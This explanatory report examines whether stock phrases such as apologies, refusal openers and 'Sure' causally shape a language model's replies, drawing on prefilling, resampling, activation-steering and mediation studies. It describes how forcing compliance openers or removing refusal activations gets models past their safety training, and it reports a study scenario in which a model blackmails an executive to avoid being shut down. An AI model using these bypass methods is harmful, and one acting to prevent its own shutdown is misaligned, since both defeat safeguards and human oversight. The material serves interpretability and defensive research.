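# Do apologies, refusal openers and other stock phrases in a language model's output affect what it does?

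## How a model writes a reply, and which parts of it are stock phrases

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most people who have used one know its stock phrases, such as the apology before a refusal, the "Sure" before a recipe, and the "You're absolutely right" after a correction. Besides sounding polite, these phrases become part of the model's input, because the program takes in everything it has written so far before it produces the next word.

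Suppose a user asks how to open a door lock without the key. One reply begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" and stops. On another try, the same model begins "Sure, here is how a pin tumbler lock works" and continues for three paragraphs. The model's processing of the request may have already settled whether it would help, in which case the opening only reflects that outcome. Or the two openings may have been almost equally likely, and whichever one the model produced led to the rest of the reply. Both explanations fit the transcripts, but knowing how a model generates text helps to tell them apart.

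### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Sure" is usually one token; "I'm sorry, but I cannot" takes about seven. Given a request x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible first token of the reply. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the second token, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply y, the probability of the whole reply is

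P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, each given the text before it, the whole reply has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51.

Every factor after the first has y₁ to the right of the bar, so the first token can affect the later ones. The formula doesn't show whether it does, because it is only the chain rule of probability, which also holds for a model whose first token makes no difference. The opener (the first few tokens of a reply) has a large effect if the lock instructions follow "Sure" 90% of the time and "I'm sorry" 2% of the time, and no effect if they follow each one half of the time. Only an experiment can measure the effect. The experiment is easy to run, because the model computes the same probabilities for the next token whether it produced "Sure" itself or an experimenter typed the word in. Researchers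 call typing in the opener "prefilling", and the typed words are a "forced opener".

The software usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model first gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose two candidate openers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the gap widens to about 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 2 it narrows to about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, the software picks the more likely opener every time. At any ordinary temperature, one model can give the same user two different openers for the same request, so chance is enough to explain the difference between the two replies about the lock.

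A model passes each token through a stack of layers before it scores the next token, and each layer turns the token into a long list of numbers, called internal activations. Researchers can read these activations and can also change them in the middle of a reply. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolkit that records a chosen layer's activations token by token during a conversation, and can add a chosen pattern to them or remove one. In the paper's example, removing a pattern associated with refusal makes a model start to answer a request for bomb-making instructions. This kind of work requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial products, so much of the causal evidence about stock phrases comes from smaller models that anyone can download.

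### What training adds

Developers build an assistant in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages, books and code. If someone asks a base model how to open a lock, it may well continue with a second question, as if the first had come from a list of forum posts. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which gives helpful answers and refuses harmful requests. Most of the stock phrases discussed here are common because of this later training. People also apologize and say "sure" in the text a base model learns from, but they start paragraphs that way less often than an aligned model does.

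An aligned model also depends on a chat template, which uses a fixed set of special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The user never sees these tokens. The opener comes directly after the marker that starts the reply, so during training the model has processed that marker followed by "Sure" or "I'm sorry" a very large number of times.

To measure how much the later training changed, researchers compare the two models' probabilities at the same point in the same text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an aligned model with probabilities P and a base model with probabilities Q,

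KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Imagine that only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, "I'm" (on the way to "I'm sorry") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. Now take a position thirty tokens later where the aligned model gives its two candidates 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. There the divergence is about 0.005. Identical probabilities would give exactly zero. The measure is not symmetrical (swapping P and Q in the first case gives 1.36), so it matters which model comes first. The numbers here are invented, but a measured curve of this kind, token by token through a reply, is one of the main pieces of evidence on why openers might matter.

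### The phrases

In this report, a stock phrase is a recurring, conventional wording that adds little or no information about what the user asked about. Six kinds come up repeatedly.

| Kind | Example | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I apologize for the confusion" | Start of a refusal, or after a user's correction |
| Refusal opener | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" | Start of a reply to a harmful request |
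| Compliance opener | "Sure, here is" | Start of a reply that does the task |
| Praise and agreement | "That's a good question"; "You're absolutely right" | Start of a reply to a question, opinion or challenge |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI language model" | Before a refusal or a statement about the model itself |
| Reasoning marker | "Wait"; "Hmm" | Inside the working that some models write out before an answer |

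These kinds of phrase overlap. "I'm sorry, but I cannot" joins an apology to a refusal, but the two are distinct because models also use each without the other.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals with categories adapted from research on how people say no. That research belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. The paper codes each reply in three layers. The first is whether the reply carried out the request fully, partly or not at all. The second, for replies that did not, is the reason given: none (a "bare" refusal), inability, company policy or ethics. The third is the wording.

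In that last layer, a refusal is explicit if it contains a phrase that directly negates the requested action, such as "I cannot", "I won't" or "I refuse". It is implicit if the phrase expresses only reluctance or an outside constraint ("I am unwilling to", "My guidelines won't allow me to"), or if there is no such phrase and the reader has to infer the refusal. Li and colleagues class "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately" as adjuncts, which accompany refusals but are not themselves refusals, even implicit ones. Other adjuncts include hedges ("I may not be able to"), statements of role ("As an AI"), expressions of sympathy, moral criticism of the request and offers of other help.

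This seems the right choice. One reply in their coding examples opens "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling", addressed to a user who had written about suicide. The first two words are the same as in the standard refusal, but here they express sympathy. A program that counted every "I'm sorry" as a refusal would label this reply correctly for the wrong reason, and would mislabel a reply that opened the same way and then did what the user had asked.

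When the coders judged whether a reply complied, they also ignored what it said about its own compliance, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to help and then don't. In another of their examples, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, declined to share code for a malicious program, saying it was "not capable of writing code", then outlined the steps that a malicious developer would take. The coders classed the reply as non-compliant because the user had asked for code and got none, but the opener was still a poor guide to the rest of the reply.

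### How models refuse now

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were run a second time with reasoning mode switched on, and the paper counts these runs as separate models, for a total of 16. This produced 3,200 replies, which were too many to code by hand, so two of the researchers coded 100 and GPT-5.5 coded the full set using the same codebook.

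In 77% of cases, the models' replies did not do what the prompt asked. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit, 70% gave an ethical reason, and 23% gave no reason. None of the 16 models hedged. "As an AI" and similar disclaimers appeared in 68% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals and in 10% or fewer of each other model's.

Refusals that give no reason are the clearest examples of stock phrases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The two Llama 3.1 models had their own fixed templates, without the apology.

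OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. GPT-4o apologized in 94% of refusals, GPT-5 in 40% and GPT-5.3 in 4%. Across the same models, the share of prompts refused rose from about 79% to 88%. Apologies may have contributed to refusing in GPT-4o, but later models refuse at least as often without them. The Llama models, which date from 2024, also refused with hardly any apologies. The apology rate doesn't follow model size in any simple way either. Qwen3-8B apologized in 14% of its refusals and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%.

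The apology may still have affected what the models that used it did. GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 differ in far more than how they word refusals, and "I can't" may have whatever effect in a later model that "I'm sorry" had in an earlier one. Comparing different models shows that models in general can do without the apology, but finding out what it does in one model requires changing the phrase in that model.

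The counts look reliable. The automated coding agreed closely with the human coding on apologies (a kappa of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less closely on subtler categories such as implied moral advice. A repeat in August 2026 with 13 of the 16 models and a partly new set of prompts gave nearly the same profile of features. But every prompt in the study was harmful, so the figures don't show how often models apologize after a mistake or praise a question. The study also did not test how readers respond.

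### What the same words do between people

One reason to suspect that "I'm sorry" does something in a model's output is that it does something when a person says it. In the classic account, *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) described utterances that look like statements but are neither true nor false, which he called performatives. For example, someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not reporting one.

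Whether saying the words performs the act depends largely on the circumstances. There must be an accepted convention that gives certain words a certain effect, the right people must invoke it in the right situation, and they must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these conditions fails, the act misfires. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name has not named the ship. Austin added that the speaker should have the appropriate feelings and intentions and should later act on them. Someone who promises insincerely abuses the procedure but has still made a promise.

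For Austin, "I apologize" is a performative, "I repent" reports a feeling, and "I am sorry" falls between the two. One of his tests is whether a person could do the same thing without saying anything. Someone can be sorry silently but can't apologize silently. He did not count merely polite phrases, such as "I am sorry to have to say …", as performatives. The chatbot's "I'm sorry, but I cannot" seems closest to these polite phrases. If it is one of them, then even when a person says it, the refusal would be in "I cannot", which is where Li and colleagues place it.

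A polite phrase can still have a social purpose. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) compared Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English, and argued that the parallels in polite wording reflect general principles of social interaction. Other scholars have disputed how well the theory applies across cultures. Its central idea is face, the public self-image that people try to protect. Face has a positive side, the wish for others to value that image, and a negative side, the wish to act without imposition. A refusal threatens both because it disappoints the person who asked and blocks what they wanted to do. An apology reduces the threat but somewhat lowers the speaker's own standing.

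Both accounts concern effects that depend on other people, who recognize a convention or feel less slighted, and a model's apology may well affect its readers in these ways. Neither account settles whether a phrase also indicates what the model will write next, helps bring it about, or lets the model do more computation. Under Austin's last condition, a person who promises ought to act accordingly, but may fail to. When a model writes "Sure", the word can affect what follows without creating any obligation, because it becomes part of the input from which the program computes the next token.

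## What it would mean for a stock phrase to do something

The claim that "Sure" or "I'm sorry" does something in a model's output could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four roles a phrase can have

A phrase has an indicator role if it reveals something about the model's state or later behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide from a résumé whether a candidate should get an interview. When "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared in the model's written reasoning, the decision was no 99% of the time. They also restarted the model just before and just after sentences of this kind, and the decisions came out almost the same either way. These sentences had almost no effect on the decisions they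 predicted, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

A phrase has a causal role if replacing it, with all else fixed, changes what the model does next. Some of the best examples are tokens that mean almost nothing. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes one from an arithmetic problem given to GPT-3.5. The model's most likely final answer was $3,528 if it wrote an opening parenthesis at one point and $504 if it wrote "by" there instead. The right answer was 21. A causal phrase always has some indicator role as well, because anyone who knows its effect can use it to predict what comes next. But the parenthesis carries no information about the model's earlier state, which was the same whichever token came next.

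The computational role does not depend on what the words mean. Every extra token gives the model another position at which to process the question before answering. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, solved 31% of small systems of equations without filler and 61% with it. On a simpler addition task, dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally. The experimenters chose the filler, so its content indicates nothing about the model.

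Not every model benefits from filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from it in earlier tests. They reported that a very small model could learn to use dots on a specially designed task, but only with specific training. They also pointed out that any undemanding string could serve as filler, including a repetition of the user's question. By that reasoning, a stock phrase such as "That's a great question" could in principle serve as filler too.

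A phrase has a social role if it changes what the reader believes or does. Suppose a company's website adds "Thanks for your patience!" below every reply after the model has finished, and leaves the line out of the model's input on the next turn. Some users may feel better treated. The line can't affect the model's processing, and because it appears under every reply, it gives no information about any particular one. Only a study of readers could detect this role. In a longer conversation, though, a social effect can become a causal one. If an apology persuades a user to drop a complaint, the user's next message changes, and that message is part of the model's input.

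### The argument that some phrases are causes

The general argument for a causal role has three premises:

1. A model conditions on its own earlier output.
2. For some stock phrases, the continuation differs greatly according to whether the phrase is present.
3. The difference is due to the phrase, and not to a state of the model that produced both the phrase and the continuation.

So some stock phrases are causes of the model's behaviour.

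Premise 1 is true by construction, because every token a model writes becomes part of its input. The model's design also means that activations at a later position in the text never affect those at an earlier one, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains. An apology can therefore change what the model does afterwards, but not how it first processed the request. Premise 1 only makes an effect possible, so the argument needs the other two premises.

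Premise 2 is empirical and fairly easy to check. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made two base models begin their replies with refusal openers, and harmful replies became far less common. Such large differences are not typical, however. Bigelow and colleagues searched GPT-3.5's replies for points where the likely outcome changed abruptly. They found at least one in 63% of replies on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a general knowledge exam, 27% on school mathematics, 7% on story writing and none on a coin-flip puzzle. The examples they describe are names, numbers and punctuation marks, not stock phrases.

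Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which is also empirical. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) concludes that aligned models largely commit to a topic before the first token. In 50 replies to each open-ended prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the base model's choices varied widely, while the aligned model kept returning to the same few topics. If a model can settle on a food in advance, it may also be able to settle on a refusal, and then the apology and the refusal would both come from the model's state before it began writing.

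The conclusion is a fairly weak claim, because one phrase in one model would make it true, provided that premises 2 and 3 both hold for that phrase. Testing it also requires a sensible measure of behaviour. Whether the reply goes on to do what the user asked is a more useful measure than the next word. After "I'm sorry, but I", the next word is very likely to be "cannot", but this only shows that the model tends to complete familiar phrases.

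### How an idle apology can look like a cause

Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. For a harmful prompt, it apologizes 95% of the time and refuses 95% of the time, and whether it apologizes is independent of whether it refuses. For a harmless prompt, both rates are 5%. This would give the following counts.

| Prompts | Replies with an apology | Of these, refusals | Replies without an apology | Of these, refusals |
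|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 9,025 (95%) | 500 | 475 (95%) |
| Harmless | 500 | 25 (5%) | 9,500 | 475 (5%) |
| Both together | 10,000 | 9,050 (90.5%) | 10,000 | 950 (9.5%) |

The apology has no effect on whether the model refuses. With or without it, the refusal rate is 95% for harmful prompts and 5% for harmless ones. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row might conclude that apologizing makes the model refuse, since 90.5% of the replies with an apology are refusals, compared with 9.5% of those without. That difference arises because harmful prompts lead to both apologies and refusals, which makes the harmfulness of the prompt a confounder.

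Real data can have the same problem. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined how likely a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was to begin a new paragraph of its reasoning with "Wait". The average probability was 25.75% when the reasoning led to a wrong answer and 15.40% when it led to a right one. "Wait" might cause errors, but hard problems might also produce both more hesitation and more errors. The authors say they did not set out to establish causation.

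Sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless solves the problem in the invented example. It wouldn't be enough in practice, because some harmful prompts are much worse than others, and the worst may lead to more apologies and more refusals. Finer sorting helps, and the finest sorting uses a single prompt.

### One prompt, many samples

Suppose a model answers the same borderline prompt 100 times at an ordinary temperature. 80 replies open with an apology, and 78 of those (97.5%) refuse. The other 20 open in some other way, and 4 of those (20%) refuse. This gap in refusal rates is causal, even though nobody intervened in any of the replies.

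In all 100 runs, the model processes the same prompt with the same internal settings, so it arrives at the same probabilities for the first token. If it was already in a state that favoured refusing, that was true in every run and can't explain why some replies refused and others didn't. A random draw picks the opener, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo in a clinical trial. If the opener made no difference, the two groups should refuse at about the same rate. The group without the apology has only 20 replies, so its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, but that is still far below the 91% to 99% range for the group with the apology.

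The same reasoning applies to an opener of several tokens, because the model samples each token randomly and has no memory except what it computes from the text so far.

However, this design measures the apology's effect only relative to whatever the model wrote instead. If most of the other 20 replies began with "Sure", the gap might exist because "Sure" leads to compliance, and the apology might have no more effect than a neutral opener. The result also applies only to this prompt. The model might refuse a much worse request 100 times out of 100, whatever the opener.

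The design also fails if the text before the phrase varies. If an apology appears in the third paragraph, something in the first two, which differ from run to run, could have led to both the apology and the refusal. Reasoning models have this problem even when the phrase opens the reply, because they write a long chain of thought first. If one run's hidden reasoning ends with "I should decline", the reply will probably contain both an apology and a refusal. To study the opener, a researcher has to hold the reasoning fixed and sample only the reply.

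### How much of the effect goes through the phrase

The phrase and the model's earlier state can both contribute to what the model does, so Premise 3 doesn't require a choice between them. Causal mediation analysis can separate their contributions. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced it as a way to analyse language models, and used it to trace how gender bias passes from the input through a model's components to its output. For a refusal opener, the analysis would measure how much of the prompt's influence on refusal passes through the opener.

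Suppose an experimenter forces each of two openers on a harmless prompt and on a harmful one, with these refusal rates:

| | Reply starts with "Sure" | Reply starts with "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 2% | 60% |
| Harmful prompt | 20% | 98% |

Suppose also that, without intervention, the model always opens with "Sure" for the harmless prompt and "I'm sorry" for the harmful one. Switching from the harmless to the harmful prompt then raises the refusal rate from 2% to 98%, a total effect of 96 percentage points. If the experimenter switches the prompt but keeps "Sure", the rate rises from 2% to 20%, so the direct effect is 18 points. The indirect effect is the other 78 points, which come from also changing the opener to "I'm sorry".

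But one could just as reasonably measure the indirect effect on the harmless prompt, where changing the opener raises the rate by only 58 points. The two parts then add up to 76, not 96, because the apology has a larger effect when the prompt is harmful. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) discusses this difficulty. Under this second definition, the parts are sure to add up to the total only in a linear model, which a neural network is not. So the share of refusals due to the opener has no single correct value, and in this example it is 81% or 60%, depending on the definition.

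Macar and colleagues ran a similar analysis on real text. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first few sentences of that reasoning and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so some of the hint's influence came through the text itself. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence, so a test of a single phrase could find almost no effect even when the wording as a whole has a large one.

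### Five tests and their weaknesses

Forcing the model to write a phrase is the most direct test of the phrase's effect, but the model may never write it on its own. If a forced "Sure" turns 70% of refusals into compliance, but the model would open that way in only one reply out of 10,000, the experiment shows that the word can cause compliance but provides very little evidence about its effect in normal use.

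Models also respond differently to text they didn't write. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. In Llama 3.1 70B and other open models, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. When a model was forced to begin with an opener about a topic it wasn't going to choose, the entropy of what followed rose. G. and Lindsey warn that behaviour after a forced opener is not the same as natural behaviour.

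Some newer models can sometimes tell that someone has inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted text favouring the option the model hadn't chosen. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged its own text as inserted. When the inserted text was part of its reasoning, the model moved away from the choice it favoured about half the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. A forced phrase may therefore seem to have little effect because the model resists inserted text in general.

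Macar and colleagues gave a model a fictional scenario in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and can blackmail him to prevent it. They then inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Studies that rely on handwritten insertions may have underestimated how much the text matters.

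Another test is to ban the phrase by setting the probability of its tokens to zero, as researchers have done with "wait" in reasoning models. If the refusal rate stays the same, the apology may have had no effect, or the model may have substituted a phrase that has the same effect, such as "Unfortunately". Whole ideas can also return. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from the blackmail reasoning, the model often expressed the same thought later on, so they regenerated the text until it no longer did and compared outcomes using only those runs. All kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important before this correction, but afterwards sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, and those about the model's own survival had almost no effect.

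Paraphrasing an apology helps to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its meaning. If "My apologies" has the same effect as "I'm sorry", the exact words probably don't matter. Replacing the apology with neutral text of the same length helps to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the extra computation the model does at those positions. Deleting the apology can't separate them, because it removes both the words and the positions.

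Any replacement for a stock phrase also differs from it in other ways. "My apologies" is less common, and the model has probably seen it in different contexts. Even neutral text can have an effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence to a model's reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled letters and numbers helped less than the same characters in order, although both are meaningless as filler. A good paraphrase test needs several paraphrases and several neutral replacements to show how much the result varies when nothing important has changed.

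A researcher can also resample from a given token, which extends the one-prompt design to phrases in the middle of a reply. The text before the phrase stays fixed, and the model continues many times from there, sometimes with the phrase and sometimes with alternatives it was reasonably likely to write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 100 continuations for each sentence. The model often replaced a sentence with one that meant the same, so they counted only replacements with a different meaning. Their measure of the importance of a sentence S is

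importance(S) = KL( P(answer | S replaced by a sentence with a different meaning) ‖ P(answer | S kept) )

Each continuation ran until the model gave an answer. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, which misses any step whose effect appears only later. That method made calculations seem most important, but plans and changes of mind mattered more when the continuations ran in full.

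Resampling works only if the model has a reasonable chance of opening its reply differently. If an opener has a probability of 99.9%, only about one reply in 1,000 is left for comparison. Resampling also takes many samples. *Forking Fast* (2026) notes that a real change is hard to tell from noise with few samples, and that the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a refusal rate near 50%, 30 samples give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and reducing that to 3 takes about 280. Bigelow and colleagues used 30 samples per alternative token, and analysing a single reply still took about a million tokens.

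Finally, researchers can leave the words unchanged and alter the model's internal activations. Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from drawing directly on a chosen sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (an average correlation of 0.20), partly because blocking measures direct effects while resampling measures total effects. Blocking also assumes that the model otherwise works normally.

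Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the filler tokens from one equation problem into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. The activations clearly affected the answer, but most of the changes only damaged it, which is much weaker evidence about what the activations represent.

Finding a pattern in the activations isn't enough to show that the model uses it. G. and Lindsey could read the model's entropy from its activations, but changing that pattern hardly changed the entropy. The entropy did change when they altered a different pattern, which tracked how surprising the latest token was. Whether the model uses the pattern is also a question for internal signals associated with refusal. A change with no effect is hard to interpret too, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can partly make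 up for it. *The Hydra Effect* is named after this self-repair.

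## What happens when a reply is made to start with a refusal

The strongest evidence that stock phrases affect what a model does comes from 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, who made base models' replies to harmful requests start with a refusal. The size of the effect depended on how the refusal was worded.

### Forced refusals in base models

The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The researchers used base and aligned versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 instructions that got a harmful reply.

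Without any intervention, the aligned Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then forced openers of this kind on the base versions, with these harmfulness rates:

| Forced opener | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
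| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The base Llama gave about 226 harmful replies without an opener and about 7 when its replies were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base Gemma gave about 282 without the opener and about 3 with it. The aligned Gemma, which had safety training, gave harmful replies 2.1% of the time with no forced opener, so the opener made the base Gemma look about as safe as the aligned one.

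The experimenters chose the opener, so an earlier state of the model can't have produced both it and the harmless continuation. Some stock phrases therefore affect what these two models write next. Qi and colleagues think this happens because, in ordinary writing, people who say they can't do something don't usually go on to do it, and a base model has learned this pattern from its training text.

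The table gives little evidence about normal use, because a base model would rarely open with a refusal on its own. The aligned versions can't provide that evidence either, since they gave almost no harmful replies with or without a forced opener. Also, a harmless reply is not always a refusal. If a base model continued "I apologize" with "for the late reply to your letter", the judge should count the reply as harmless, even though the model had lost track of the request without refusing it.

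### What the apology adds

Gemma gave fewer harmful replies when made to start with "I cannot" than with "I apologize" (8.7% against 14.1%), but Llama gave slightly more (16.4% against 14.4%). Li and colleagues' classification treats the apology as secondary. If its effect on the model were also secondary, "I cannot" should reduce harmful replies far more than "I apologize" does, and only Gemma's results lean that way.

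"I apologize, but I cannot" reduced harmful replies much more than either part alone. Adding "but I cannot" to the apology cut the rate from about 14% in both models to 2.1% in Llama and 1.0% in Gemma. Putting the apology before "I cannot" cut it by a factor of about eight. In Llama, "I apologize" alone leaves 21% of the original harmful replies and "I cannot" alone leaves 24%. If each part has the same proportional effect with or without the other, together they should leave about 5% of the original 68.6% rate, or 3.4%. The same calculation for Gemma gives 1.4%. The measured rates are a little lower than these predictions, but so few harmful replies remain that the difference may be due to chance.

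So the apology contributes to the effect in these models, but neither half of the phrase accounts for all of it. A plausible explanation is that each half is ambiguous on its own. For example, "I apologize for the delay" and "I cannot recommend this highly enough" don't refuse a request. Few common continuations of "I apologize, but I cannot" are anything other than a refusal. Ambiguity would also explain why "I cannot fulfill" works better than "I cannot".

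The most effective opener is also the longest, so its length might explain its effect. A longer opener moves the reply further from what the model would otherwise have written. The table has no neutral opener of the same length, so we can't tell whether the effect comes from the meaning of the words or just from interrupting the reply.

### Where aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues tested where in a reply safety training has its effect. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from another model, ran these pairs through the aligned and base versions of Llama and Gemma, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

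Suppose a base model writes the first word of a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, given that word, writes the rest with probability 0.2. By the chain rule, the whole answer has probability 0.1. If training reduces the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0002, and the model looks safe in ordinary use. But once a reply contains that first word, the rest still follows with probability 0.2. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment, and they attribute it to training that doesn't account for how far into a reply its effect reaches.

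When an aligned model's reply to a harmful request starts with something other than a refusal, the model becomes much less likely to refuse.

The divergence curve alone doesn't prove that the opener determines whether a model refuses. Any two competent models probably agree more in the middle of a sentence than at the start of a reply, where many words are possible, so some of the decline would appear in harmless text too. The models were also given answers they had not written, which can change their behaviour. Still, at the later positions an aligned model could in principle give a high probability to breaking off and refusing, while the base model would not. Low divergence there means the aligned models seldom did so.

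### One word as a defence

If the first words matter this much, a developer could protect a model by choosing them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, tried this with a single token. They collected two refusals from each model for each of 36 harmful requests and counted the first tokens of the 72 refusals. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, 87.5% began with "I" and the rest with "As" or "It". They then drew the first token of each new reply from that model's distribution, whether or not the request was harmful, and let the model write the rest as usual.

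They tested the method against eight kinds of attack that aim to get past a model's safety training. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This measure is crude, so they also had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Two people checked 50 replies per model that the phrase list had classed as harmless and found no harmful ones. For three of the models, all aligned versions with about 7 billion parameters, the averages over the eight attacks were as follows.

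| Model | Successful attacks, normal first token | Successful attacks, chosen first token | Harmfulness score, normal | Harmfulness score, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 8% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 15% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 11% | 1% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

On a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 18%, while another's fell only from 30% to 22%.

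This result is more surprising than the one for "I apologize, but I cannot", because "I" is not itself a refusal. When someone asked Llama-2 how to wrap a present, the reply that was forced to start with "I" began "I'm glad you asked!" and went on to give instructions. On 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones, forcing "I" raised the refusal rate from 41.2% to 42.4% in Llama-2, from 34% to 36% in Vicuna and from 2% to 4% in Qwen2.5. The rise was larger in Gemma-2, from 12% to 20.8%, or about 22 more refusals. So "I" makes "I cannot" an easy continuation, but whether the model continues that way depends heavily on the request.

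The longer the forced opener, the less the request affected the reply. In Llama-2, forcing one token from typical refusals reduced the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 1.5%, forcing two reduced it by about 11%, and forcing four reduced it by about 24%. The extra tokens hardly improved the harmfulness score under attack. Even one token can reduce performance when the output format is strict. Qwen2.5 solved 72% of a set of programming problems normally and 63% with the forced token, after the researchers removed the introductory sentences it produced.

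Gu and colleagues also tested a neutral opening word, which Qi and colleagues' table lacks. Under one of the attacks, they forced "Hi" in place of the usual refusal token. In Vicuna, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with no intervention, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with the refusal token. In Llama-2, the figures were 18%, 18% and 0%. Gu and colleagues call the benefit of "Hi" marginal. That is fair for Llama-2, but in Vicuna "Hi" achieved about half of the reduction that the refusal token did, or a little over a third when measured by GPT-4's harmfulness scores. A good part of the defence in Vicuna may therefore come just from stopping the model from starting the way the attack intended.

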